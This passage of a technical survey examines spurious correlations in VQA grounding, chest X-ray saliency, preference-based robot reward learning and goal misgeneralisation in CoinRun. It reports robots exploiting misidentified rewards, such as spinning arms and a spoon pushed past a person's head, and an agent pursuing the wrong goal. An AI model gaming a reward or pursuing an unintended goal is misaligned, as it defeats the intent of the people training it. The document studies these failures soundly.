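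Because the test roughly reverses the correlation, a model can do well by using the correlate in reverse. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) guessed answers at random, favouring those that were rare for each question type in training. These guesses ignored the images but scored 83% on yes/no questions, beating every published method in their comparison. They also took a trained UpDn model and ruled out its highest-scoring answer to each question. This raised its accuracy on yes/no test questions from 43% to 82%, but lowered it from 79% to 44% on yes/no questions held out from the training data.

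### Training with attention maps

Two methods from 2019, HINT and SCR, were meant to make models use the right part of the image. HINT relies on maps of human attention. To make these maps, people answered questions about a blurred image and used a mouse to sharpen the parts they needed to see. SCR can use the same maps, but it worked better with regions taken from people's written explanations of the answers.

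An object detector first divides the image into regions and describes each region i by a list of numbers v_i. The model's sensitivity to that region, for an answer a, is the sum of the input gradients over those numbers:

S(a, v_i) = Σ_j ∂P(a | image, question) / ∂v_ij.

HINT penalises the model when it ranks two regions differently from the human map. Suppose people give a dog a score of 0.9, the grass 0.3 and the sky 0.1, while the model's sensitivities are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. HINT penalises the model for ranking the grass and the sky above the dog, but not for ranking the grass above the sky, as people did. SCR only separates important regions from unimportant ones. It penalises the model if the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one, or if the region that most supports the correct answer supports a wrong answer even more.

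Unlike Ross's penalty, HINT and SCR also require larger gradients for relevant inputs. Both methods raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP by eight to ten points.

### The same gain from wrong maps

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with two kinds of wrong cue. For irrelevant cues, they subtracted each human score from 1, so the sky in the example would matter most and the dog least. For random cues, they drew each region's score at random. The table gives percent accuracy averaged over five runs. "Other" questions are those not answered with yes, no or a number.

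| Method and cues | Training | Test, all | Test, yes/no | Test, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, no cues | 84.0 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 |
| HINT, human | 73.9 | 48.2 | 65.2 | 47.5 |
| HINT, irrelevant | 71.2 | 48.0 | 67.2 | 47.1 |
| HINT, random | 72.0 | 48.1 | 66.9 | 46.9 |
| SCR, human | 75.9 | 49.1 | 70.3 | 48.0 |
| SCR, irrelevant | 75.7 | 49.2 | 73.4 | 46.4 |
| SCR, random | 70.0 | 49.1 | 74.7 | 45.1 |
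| Zero targets, no cues | 78.0 | 48.9 | 69.8 | 47.8 |

Drawing new random scores in every pass through the data made no difference either (48.1% for HINT and 49.2% for SCR). The versions of each method did not differ significantly from one another, though all of them differed significantly from plain UpDn.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation: the extra loss kept the model from fitting the training data so closely. The model's bias towards answering "no" weakened, which helps when "yes" is the more common answer in the test. Nearly all of the improvement came from yes/no questions, which supports this explanation. Accuracy on counting questions, which depend heavily on finding the right objects, stayed between 11% and 14%.

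Although the totals are equal, SCR scored 2.9 points higher on "other" questions with human cues than with random ones. But the last row of the table, where no cues were used, is within 0.2 points of SCR's score with human cues, so the difference may only mean that the random cues did some harm.

That last row is the researchers' own regulariser, which trains the model partly towards a score of zero for every answer, including the correct one:

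L = BCE(p, a) + λ · BCE(p, 0).

Here p holds the model's probabilities for all the answers, a marks the correct ones, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is the usual classification loss, applied to each answer separately. The paper gives λ as 1 in the main text and 2 in the appendix. The row in the table shows the result of applying this loss to a fixed 1% of the training data. Applying it to all the data gave 48.2%.

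The gradient of this loss suggests how it could weaken a habit. For each answer's raw score, the gradient is (1 + λ)p − a, and a positive value lowers the score. Suppose λ is 1, the correct answer is "no", and the model gives "no" a probability of 0.9 and "yes" 0.1. The loss then lowers the score for "no" with a strength of 0.8 and the score for "yes" with a strength of only 0.2, so the model favours "no" less even though it is correct. If training continued to the minimum, however, every probability would shrink by the same factor and the ranking would not change. The gain therefore probably depends on stopping early, and the researchers report results after eight passes.

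Regularisation may not be the only source of HINT's and SCR's gains. Attention maps exist for only about 9% of the questions, and Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned HINT on those alone. Teney and colleagues point out that the answers in this subset resemble the test answers more than those in the full training set do. Training on this subset could therefore raise the test score whatever the maps contain. Zero targets also produced a gain on the full data, so the subset isn't necessary for one, but it may still have contributed.

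### Where the models looked

Shrestha and colleagues also measured whether the models became more sensitive to the relevant regions. With human cues, the rank correlation between HINT's sensitivities and the human maps was 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.01 for plain UpDn and about 0.05 for HINT with random cues. SCR's correlation was higher with irrelevant cues (0.06) than with human ones (0.03).

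For each correct answer, they then checked whether the region the model was most sensitive to was among the three most relevant to people. Each method did best with human cues, but even then the region was not among those three in 70% of cases for HINT and 80% for SCR. The human maps had therefore barely changed which regions the models relied on. The experiment is strong evidence that the gains did not come from better use of the image, but it gives little indication of what would happen if a method did redirect a model.

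The researchers also argue that a model that really used the image would not lose so much accuracy on the training set. This argument is less convincing, because giving up a correlate can lower accuracy wherever the correlate still predicts the label, as it did for the sugar-beet network.

### Chest X-rays

A related problem appears in medical imaging. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks on chest X-rays with masks that marked the relevant area. One task was to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the sick patients in training came from one of two image collections. The other was to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the sick patients in training had been X-rayed from the same direction. Each test set reversed the link found in the training data.

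The researchers compared Ross's gradient penalty with several alternatives. GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores with respect to pixels outside the mask. ActDiff shuffles the pixels outside the mask and penalises any change this causes in the network's internal representation. The table gives the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing, and the overlap between the mask and the pixels with the largest input gradients, which is 1 when they match exactly.

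| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Only on images shuffled outside the mask | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross's gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from well below chance to 0.68, close to the 0.76 that ordinary training reached without the misleading link, but its overlap with the mask fell slightly. GradMask had the best overlap but did no better than guessing. In a synthetic task, where the correlate was a box in the corner of the image, better overlap and better accuracy went together.

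One explanation is that the direction of an X-ray alters the whole picture, including the lungs, so no mask can separate it from the disease. The heat maps may also misrepresent what the network used. In either case, the heat maps are poor evidence of redirection. None of the methods in the comparison used random masks, so ActDiff's gain could come partly from regularisation. ActDiff also lowered the AUC for pneumonia from 0.76 to 0.60 when there was no misleading link to correct.

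### When human annotations beat random ones

The main reply to Shrestha and colleagues is *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), which adds four terms to the ordinary loss. The model must give the correct answer when it sees only the important regions, and roughly equal probabilities to all answers when it sees only the unimportant ones. It must also have low sensitivity to unimportant regions, and its sensitivities must agree with the human scores.

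UpDn was tested on three datasets. CLEVR-XAI contains computer-generated scenes with exact masks, GQA contains photographs with automatically generated questions, and VQA-HAT contains photographs with human attention maps. In each, the frequency of question types or answers shifted between training and test. The table gives accuracy on the shifted tests. "Random hiding" trains the model to answer correctly with randomly chosen regions hidden, so it needs no annotations.

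| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Random hiding | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| HINT's ranking loss | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| VisFIS, human or exact annotations | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random annotations | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

VisFIS also improved accuracy on ordinary test questions in all three datasets. On CLEVR-XAI, the 4.7-point lead over random hiding is the fairest estimate of what the annotations contributed. The gap of more than ten points between real and random annotations overstates their contribution, because fixed random marks can hide the object a question is about while the model is still trained to give the right answer, which teaches it to guess.

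To see which terms used the information, Ying and colleagues gave random annotations to one term at a time on CLEVR-XAI:

| Term with random annotations | Accuracy on the shifted test |
|---|---|
| None | 43.8 |
| Correct answer from important regions | 36.7 |
| Agreement with human scores | 39.6 |
| Equal probabilities without important regions | 41.9 |
| Low sensitivity to unimportant regions | 44.2 |

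The last term is the closest to Ross's gradient penalty, and it worked just as well with random annotations, so any benefit it brought to VisFIS did not depend on marking the right regions. The terms that hide parts of the image made more use of the annotations. Similarly, Heo and colleagues got better results by changing the marked inputs than by penalising gradients alone.

VisFIS improved accuracy even though the average agreement between the model's sensitivities and the human scores fell from 28.8 to 22.7, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Ying and colleagues attribute this to explanations that don't reflect what the model used. They tested each explanation by hiding or keeping the regions it picked out and measuring the change in the model's confidence. When an explanation passed this test, the model was right about 90% of the time if the explanation closely matched the human one, and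 about 12.5% of the time if it matched poorly. Among explanations that failed the test, agreement with people had almost no relation to accuracy.

### Missing objects and tests that need the image

Human annotations can be partly random by the time they reach the model. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that the object detector had correctly captured everything relevant for only 30% of the GQA training questions they used. If the detector mistakes a cow for a horse, a loss that directs the model to that region teaches it to answer "cow" from the description of a horse. Matching annotations to regions by position alone, as is usual, marked 5.4 regions per question as relevant, when only 2.6 contained the right object.

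They corrected the training inputs, matched regions by content as well as position, and tested UpDn on shifted questions for which the detector had captured all the relevant objects. VisFIS's lead over training without annotations grew from 1.7 points to 6.3, and HINT went from 1.1 points behind that baseline to 1.6 ahead. When they kept the corrected inputs but matched regions by position alone, VisFIS scored 2.4 points lower and HINT 0.7 lower. This comparison, a mild form of the random control, suggests that accurate annotations matter more to VisFIS than to HINT.

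The tests are also flawed, because changing the answer frequencies in VQA-CP did not make the image necessary. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024), UpDn answered 36% of the VQA-CP questions correctly without properly relying on the relevant image regions, and only 14% while relying on them.

Reich and Schultz built a test, GQA-AUG, which keeps the question and changes the relevant object. If the original answer is "cat", they replace the cat in the model's input with a dog or a bird, and the correct answer changes with it. The two versions form a counterfactual pair, and the question's wording doesn't indicate which one the model has received. UpDn's accuracy fell from 40% on the original versions to 16% on the altered ones. After training on corrected inputs, with no attention maps in the loss, it scored 42% on the originals and 64% on the altered versions.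 These models received each object's name as a word vector, so the task is mostly to find the right object and copy its name. Even so, the result suggests that UpDn had made too little use of the image partly because the training inputs were unreliable.

### What a convincing experiment needs

An experiment on annotations should run the random control in two versions, one with fixed random marks, which can teach a wrong rule, and one with marks redrawn in every pass, which mostly add noise. Each version needs its own tuning, because a loss weight that suits accurate marks may be too strong for random ones. The comparison should also include a method tuned just as carefully that uses no annotations, such as zero targets or random hiding.

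Researchers should test the same trained model on both ordinary and shifted questions. Those who used VQA-CP often retrained their model on VQA v2 to measure ordinary accuracy, which can hide how much of that accuracy a method loses. Teney and colleagues showed this with a simple regulariser that lowers the score of the correct answer when the question comes with a random image. It reached 55.4% on the VQA-CP test, above every published method they listed, but lost 10.5 points on questions held out from the training data. After retraining on VQA v2, the loss appeared to be only 2.7 points. They recommend holding out 8,000 training questions to measure ordinary accuracy, choosing settings without using the shifted test, and concentrating on "other" questions, where guessing rarely works.

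Heat maps proved unreliable, so evidence of redirection should come from changing the image and checking whether the answer changes correctly, as in GQA-AUG. VisFIS had the random control but relied on shifted answer frequencies, while Reich and Schultz used GQA-AUG to study corrected inputs instead of annotation losses. Most models in these experiments date from 2018 to 2021 and choose from a fixed list of answers. The results may therefore not carry over to current vision-language models, which write their own answers and learn from far more images and text.

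## Robot preferences labelled with reasons

People often train robots by watching two recordings of a robot's behaviour and choosing the better one. A reward model learns from these choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the robot to score highly on that model. This training can amplify a small error in the reward model, because the robot searches for whatever behaviour scores best.

### Accurate reward models, failing robots

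*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect in simulation. In Reacher, a jointed arm must touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoon of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a known true reward, which the researchers used to choose the better recording in 52,326 comparisons. The table gives the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons and the success rates of robots trained on the learned reward and on the true reward.

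| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reward models scored the failing robots higher than the successful ones, so the fault was in the learned reward, not the reinforcement learning. Tien and colleagues use the term "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward has low error on held-out comparisons but produces poor behaviour when a robot optimises it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls much the same problem "reward confusion".

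The Reacher arm folded up and spun. High speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training recordings, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. The arm spun so much faster than any arm in those recordings that its reward for speed outweighed the reward for reaching the target.

Feeding failed for a different reason. Let d be the spoon's distance from the mouth, negative in front of the face and positive behind the head. The true reward includes −|d|, but in front of the face −|d| equals d, and in nearly all the recordings the spoon approached from the front, so the reward model learned to reward d instead. A spoon 10 cm behind the mouth should score −10, but the learned rule gives it +10. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the head and even past it.

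Removing the inputs that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved results on Reacher. It didn't help on Feeding, where the model had misused an input that did affect the true reward. More comparisons did not solve the problem either. The researchers repeatedly sampled ten recordings from the latest robot, added to the training data comparisons that included them, and retrained both the reward model and the robot. After 50 rounds the reward was still misidentified, although the new data included the robot's own failures. Penalising the robot for leaving familiar states made its behaviour worse.

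### Splitting a behaviour along the reason

Tien and colleagues suggest asking people which features matter. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, do this by attaching a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe, uses a pretrained language encoder to convert the task description into a list of numbers θ and the reason into a list ψ. A second network, the only part that training changes, converts a recorded behaviour τ into a list φ(τ) of the same length. The score is the dot product

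r(τ) = φ(τ) · θ.

ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

φ_∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ,  φ_⊥ = φ − φ_∥.

The score splits the same way, into r_∥ = φ_∥ · θ and r_⊥ = φ_⊥ · θ. For each comparison, let d_∥ and d_⊥ be the preferred behaviour's score minus the rejected one's in each part. Training combines three losses.

The reason loss, −ln σ(d_∥), is the usual Bradley–Terry loss applied only to the part along the reason, so this part must predict the choice by itself.

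The consistency loss keeps the other part from explaining the choice. The strict variant, ReCouPLe-EC, uses d_⊥², which is zero only if both behaviours score the same apart from the reason. The loose variant, ReCouPLe-IC, uses

−ln σ(d_∥ − d_⊥) − ln σ(d_∥ + d_⊥).

Its first term favours a larger lead along the reason than elsewhere, and its second is the ordinary loss on the whole score.

The ratio loss, max(0, |r_∥| / (|r_∥| + |r_⊥| + ε) − α), becomes positive when the part along the reason makes up more than a share α of the score. It stops that part from absorbing everything else the network has learned about the task. (The small number ε prevents division by zero.)

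For a fixed d_∥, the loose consistency loss is also smallest when d_⊥ is zero, but it pushes d_⊥ towards zero much less strongly than the strict loss does. With d_∥ = 4 and d_⊥ = 1, its slope with respect to d_⊥ is about 0.04, compared with 2 for the strict loss. Hwang and colleagues intend the loose variant for comparisons where the behaviours also differ in legitimate ways that the reason doesn't mention.

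### Two cubes and a misleading colour

To test ReCouPLe, the researchers adapted four tasks from the robot simulator ManiSkill. Each scene contains a large cube and a small one, and the robot should handle the large one. In training, the large cube is always red in Pick and Pull and always blue in Push and Place. The test swaps the colours, so a reward model that relied only on colour would get every comparison wrong.

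A small example shows how the split could help. Let s be +1 if the robot handles the large cube and −1 if it handles the small one, and let c be +1 for the red cube and −1 for the blue one. In training, c = s in Pick and c = −s in Place. Suppose ψ = (1, 0), and θ is (1, 1) for Pick and (1, −1) for Place. The table compares three ways the network could represent a behaviour.

| φ | Score in Pick | Score in Place | Part of score along the reason |
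|---|---|---|---|
| (s, 0) | s | s | s |
| (0, c) | c | −c | 0 |
| (c, 0) | c | c | c |

The first two representations predict every training choice correctly. The first uses size, and the second uses colour but reverses its sign depending on the task description. An ordinary reward model could learn either, even though its training data includes both colour patterns. Under ReCouPLe, the second fails because the part of its score along the reason is always zero, so it can't explain any choice. The third puts colour along the reason but then gets every Place comparison wrong, so only size works in both tasks.

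This argument works only if the tasks have opposite colour links. If the robot trained only on Pick, the third representation would satisfy the reason and consistency losses just as well as the first, because the behaviour network hasn't learned what "larger" looks like when training starts. Even with both tasks, the network could identify the task from the robot's movements and store c for Pick and −c for Place along the reason. That rule is more complicated than using size, which may be why training tends not to produce it. Hwang and colleagues did not test this account by running ReCouPLe on one task alone.

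They generated 1,000 comparisons per task and gave the reward model each cube's colour, size and position as numbers. The table shows percent accuracy on the colour-swapped test, averaged over three training runs. The "auxiliary loss" row uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss plus a second loss that trains φ · ψ to predict the same choice.

| Training | Pick, two tasks | Place, two tasks | Pick, four tasks | Push, four tasks | Place, four tasks | Pull, four tasks |
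|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task separately, no reasons | 54.0 | 83.0 | 54.0 | 98.7 | 83.0 | 86.7 |
| Tasks together, no reasons | 60.0 | 82.0 | 70.7 | 100.0 | 84.0 | 90.7 |
| Reasons as an auxiliary loss | 62.0 | 80.0 | 70.0 | 98.0 | 80.7 | 91.3 |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 82.0 | 94.0 | 77.3 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 86.0 |
| ReCouPLe, loose | 63.3 | 80.7 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 80.7 | 86.7 |

With two tasks, the strict variant raised accuracy on Pick by 22 points over joint training without reasons, and by 28 over training on Pick alone. The loose variant hardly helped, which is consistent with its weak push on d_⊥. On Pull, both variants did worse than joint training without reasons. Push left almost no room for improvement, because even the model trained on Push alone scored 98.7%.

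The strict variant's accuracy on Pick rose from 73.3% with 200 comparisons per task to 91.3% with 2,000, while the accuracy of the model without reasons rose from 57.3% to 69.3%. Accuracy with the auxiliary loss rose 14 points on Pick between 1,000 and 2,000 comparisons per task, although the paper claims that the other methods quickly reach a ceiling.

The strict variant also worked when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons and the rest used the ordinary loss. It scored 78.3% on Pick and 94.0% on Place. Labellers would therefore not need to explain every choice.

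### Separating the reasons from the mix of tasks

When the reward model received camera images instead of numbers, it relied much more on colour. The two-task version of this experiment used Pick and Push, with 500 comparisons per task.

| Training | Pick, two tasks | Push, two tasks | Pick, four tasks | Push, four tasks | Place, four tasks | Pull, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task separately, no reasons | 16.7 | 61.0 | 16.7 | 61.0 | 46.0 | 5.3 |
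| Tasks together, no reasons | 16.7 | 67.3 | 53.3 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 58.7 |
| Reasons as an auxiliary loss | 29.0 | 81.3 | 80.7 | 96.7 | 94.7 | 83.3 |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 70.7 | 98.7 | 96.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| ReCouPLe, loose | 43.3 | 92.7 | 96.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 98.7 |

The strict variant's rise from 16.7% to 70.7% on Pick is the largest gain from reasons in either table. Both models trained on the same two tasks, so the mix of tasks can't explain the gain.

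But the mix of tasks matters a great deal even without reasons. Going from two tasks to four raised accuracy on Pick from 16.7% to 53.3%. Averaged over all four tasks, accuracy was 32% with separate training and 71% with joint training. Using reasons in an auxiliary loss raised it to 89%, and ReCouPLe's split, in either variant, raised it to 98.5%. A colour rule is probably harder to learn when it must change sign between two pairs of tasks than between two single tasks, which makes size relatively easier to learn.

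When the model received numbers instead of images, reasons added little once it had four tasks. Joint training without reasons averaged 86.4% on the colour-swapped tests, and the strict variant averaged 87.8%. Collecting comparisons from tasks with conflicting correlates may therefore provide much of the benefit without asking for reasons. Randomly varying an environment's irrelevant features relies on the same principle.

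### Keeping the rest of the score neutral

The auxiliary loss and ReCouPLe's reason loss train almost the same quantity. The part of the score along the reason is

r_∥ = (φ · ψ)(ψ · θ) / ‖ψ‖²,

and the factor (ψ · θ) / ‖ψ‖² depends only on the two texts. If that factor is positive, both losses push φ · ψ up for the preferred behaviour and down for the rejected one. The difference is that the auxiliary loss leaves the ordinary score free to use colour through the other directions of φ.

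When Hwang and colleagues removed the consistency loss, average accuracy on the two colour-swapped tasks fell from 87.2% to 72.6%, close to the 71.0% that joint training without reasons and the auxiliary loss each achieved. With four tasks, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 74.5%, well below that of joint training without reasons. The consistency loss is therefore essential to the improvement. The role of the ratio loss is less clear, because they removed it only together with the consistency loss, which gave 72.7% on two tasks and 73.0% on four.

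*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) tested human-annotated reasons as an auxiliary loss. People compared recordings of a simulated off-road robot in 350 queries and tagged each choice with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". A small network learned to predict both the choice and the tags. The researchers also tried a smoothing loss that uses no reasons and penalises large rewards and sudden changes in reward between steps.

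They then trained robots on the task's own reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the learned reward. The ratings in the table show how often three annotators preferred the robot's path, without knowing which method had produced each path. All figures are percentages.

| Reward model's training | Success, weight 0.1 | Rating, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Rating, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7 | 33.1 | 65.0 | 23.1 |
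| Choices and reasons | 73.3 | 65.4 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| Choices and smoothing | 75.0 | 68.3 | 81.7 | 81.8 |
| Choices, reasons and smoothing | 78.3 | 67.2 | 73.3 | 80.0 |

Adding reasons to the choices appears to double or nearly triple the ratings. But smoothing did at least as well without reasons, much as training towards zero targets did as well as training towards human attention maps in visual question answering. Adding reasons to smoothing raised success at one weight and lowered it at the other. The study did not test under distribution shift, so we can't tell from the ratings whether reasons changed which features the reward model used.

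An auxiliary loss can also teach the network to predict the tags without affecting the reward. In this network, the reward and the tags share a hidden layer but have separate outputs, so the network can predict "safe clearance" correctly even if the reward output does not depend on clearance. Similarly, a chatbot that learned to give a reason after a stock refusal may not have refused for that reason.

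### More varied reasons and a new task

In the cube experiments, the same reason explained every choice. The researchers used Meta-World, another simulator, to test more varied reasons. Its reward for each task is a weighted sum of components such as grip, lift and progress towards the goal. A program chose the behaviour with the higher total and then picked a component at random as the reason, favouring those on which the chosen behaviour had the largest lead. If that behaviour led by 2 on grip and by 1 on progress, for example, the program would give grip as the reason 73% of the time and progress 27%.

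In one experiment, floor colour indicated the better recording in training, with opposite colours for two tasks, Push and Push-Wall. The test swapped the colours. Joint training without reasons scored 36.7% on Push and 22.7% on Push-Wall, the strict variant scored 71.3% and 76.0%, and the loose variant scored 79.3% and 90.0%. The loose variant's advantage fits its purpose of handling recordings that differ in many respects, as these did. The rejected robots had moved with ten times as much random noise, which also made the true difference unusually easy to recognise. The experiment had no run that used reasons as an auxiliary loss, so it can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the split.

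Another experiment tested whether training with reasons helps on a task absent from training. The reward models were trained on Push, Push-Wall and Pick-Place-Wall, then tested on Pick-Place, which has no wall. Joint training scored 54.7% without reasons and 55.3% with the auxiliary loss. The strict variant scored 66.3% and the loose one 62.7%. The test had only 100 comparisons, so sampling error alone is about five points. On Push-Wall, one of the training tasks, the strict variant scored 84.3% and the loose one 82.3%, both below the 89.3% for joint training without reasons.

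Hwang and colleagues also trained simulated robots on the learned rewards. Robots trained with either variant of ReCouPLe succeeded more often on Pick-Place than those trained with the other methods. In the cube tasks, they report a noticeable advantage for ReCouPLe on Pick and Pull, although its reward model had been less accurate than the others on Pull. Accuracy on a shifted test is therefore an imperfect guide to behaviour, but it is more informative than ordinary test accuracy, which was misleadingly high in the experiments on reward misidentification.

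### Asking about features

Earlier methods let people give reasons in a more structured form. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) asks people to compare two items, to compare them again feature by feature, and to describe which features mattered. In one task, the items are mushrooms with six features, including colour, shape and smell. The method assumes that any feature a person doesn't mention was irrelevant to that choice. It then creates a new comparison by swapping the two items' values for that feature and keeping the person's original choice.

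In the forum example, suppose a moderator prefers a comment with neither threats nor swearing to one with both, and names the threat as the reason. Swapping the swearing between the two comments gives a second comparison, in which friendly swearing beats a polite threat. Swearing now appears once in a preferred comment and once in a rejected one, so it no longer correlates with the verdict. If the two items differ in k unmentioned features, swapping them in every combination turns one comparison into 2^k.

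With simulated users, this method needed fewer comparisons than plain preferences to learn accurate rewards. The advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered, because each answer then ruled out the other five. The method also did better in a flight-booking task, in which GPT-4 converted descriptions written by real people into lists of relevant features.

It is risky to assume that features a person doesn't mention don't matter to them. Someone who rejects a flight for its price may also dislike long stops without saying so, and the swapped comparison then teaches the model that stops make no difference. ReCouPLe's strict variant has a similar weakness, since it penalises any difference in score that the stated reason doesn't cover. Similarly, when editors changed only a film reviewer's overall opinion, the edited reviews taught that the remarks about the plot made no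 difference.

Peng and colleagues assume that the reward is a sum of separate scores for known features. A camera image doesn't come with a list of features, and in text it is hard to swap a property such as toxicity without changing anything else. ReCouPLe avoids the need for a feature list by using the reason's embedding as a direction. Its auxiliary-loss baseline adapts Peng and colleagues' feature comparisons but leaves out the swaps, so the baseline's poor results are weak evidence about their full method.

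### Marking what mattered in a game

*Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) introduces EXPAND, a method that trains a game-playing agent on the game's reward and a trainer's "good" or "bad" ratings of its actions. Instead of describing the objects that mattered, the trainer draws boxes around them with help from an object detector.

The agent estimates a value for each possible action. A "good" verdict trains it to value the judged action at least as highly as any other, and a "bad" verdict trains it to value that action below the best alternative by a fixed margin. EXPAND blurs everything outside the boxes in several ways and trains the agent to follow the same verdict on the blurred images. Another loss penalises differences between the agent's action values for the original and blurred images. Heo and colleagues' changes to marked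 inputs work on the same principle.

The experiments covered a taxi game and four Atari games, and a program acted as the trainer in most of the experiments. In the taxi game and Pong, EXPAND learned a nearly optimal strategy from 35% fewer samples. In Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than learning from "good" and "bad" verdicts alone. Blurring whole images or cropping them at random did not help, so the gain did not come merely from extra copies of the images. Boxes around the wrong objects would have been a closer control. Training the agent's attention map to match the boxes, as with the image classifiers, failed in all five games.

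In a trial with human trainers on Enduro, a driving game, EXPAND again beat verdicts alone. In about 30 minutes, trainers averaged 2,026 verdicts with boxes or 2,405 without, so marking objects took little extra time. Each method had only three runs. Guan and colleagues measured how fast the agents learned and did not change which objects predicted success, so their results don't show whether the boxes changed which objects the agents relied on or only helped them learn sooner.

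### Reasons from people and wrong reasons

ReCouPLe's reasons all came from programs that knew the true reward, and all its experiments were in simulation. Real people may give vague reasons, forget the main one, or invent one after choosing. Peng and colleagues partly tested this with 36 people, 12 for each kind of question. Those who described the important features did not report significantly more frustration or take significantly longer than those who only compared mushrooms. Those who rated every feature found the task harder and took longer. With such small groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in effort. The participants also used a scoring rule the researchers gave them, so they did not have to work out the reasons for their own preferences.

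A robot could also help people give useful reasons by naming the feature it is unsure about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a user study with a real robot arm. The robot only asked for demonstrations in one condition, first showed what it had learned in another, and described the uncertain feature in words in a third. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies the idea to preferences, using explanations that name the unclear feature before people compare behaviours. Both designs could produce more relevant feedback, but a robot can only ask about features it already represents.

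None of the robot studies replaced correct reasons with wrong ones. This omission matters most for the cube experiments, where "the cube is larger" accompanied every comparison and so gave the reward model no information about any particular pair. In the two-number example, the reason helped by giving both tasks a shared direction. An unrelated sentence might do the same if its embedding had a positive dot product with both task descriptions.

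The researchers also replaced the single reason with 16 paraphrases per task, such as "cube is bigger" and "smaller cube is not picked". The strict variant's accuracy on Pick rose from 82.0% to 86.7%. They conclude that the network learned the shared meaning of the paraphrases, but the result would be much the same if the meaning hardly mattered. Training with "the cube is red" or a sentence about the weather would distinguish the two explanations. For Meta-World, where the reasons vary, shuffling them between comparisons would be the natural control.

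*Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) reports a test of this kind on language models. It compared original reasons with shuffled ones and with ones that stated the opposite, and concluded that the quality of the reasons matters for preference training. The language model receives each reason as text, whereas ReCouPLe reduces it to a direction, so the conclusion may not carry over to robots.

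## Moving the coin in CoinRun

In environment randomisation, developers vary features of a single task that should not matter, so that these features stop predicting the feedback. Mixing robot tasks with opposite colour links did the same across several tasks. A standard test case for randomisation is CoinRun, a video game in which the feedback is a reward rather than a penalty.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents handle levels they did not train on. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past stationary and moving obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Only the coin brings a reward. The level ends when the character dies, takes the coin or reaches the limit of 1,000 steps. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on as many as its developers like.

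Getting the coin and going to the right end are different goals, but they earn the same reward in these levels because the agent can't do one without the other. As when threats and swearing always occur together, more training of the same kind can't show which goal the developers meant.

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), a revised version of the paper, reports the same behaviour across ten random seeds.

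The revised title is now the usual name for this failure. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. To separate this from mere incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a recorded run τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R),  p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d).

The probability p_agt is an average, over possible goals R, of how likely an agent pursuing each goal would be to produce the run. The probability p_dev is the same kind of average over fixed rules d, which turn observations into actions without regard to any goal. The weights η represent how plausible each goal or rule is beforehand. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in the test and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average.

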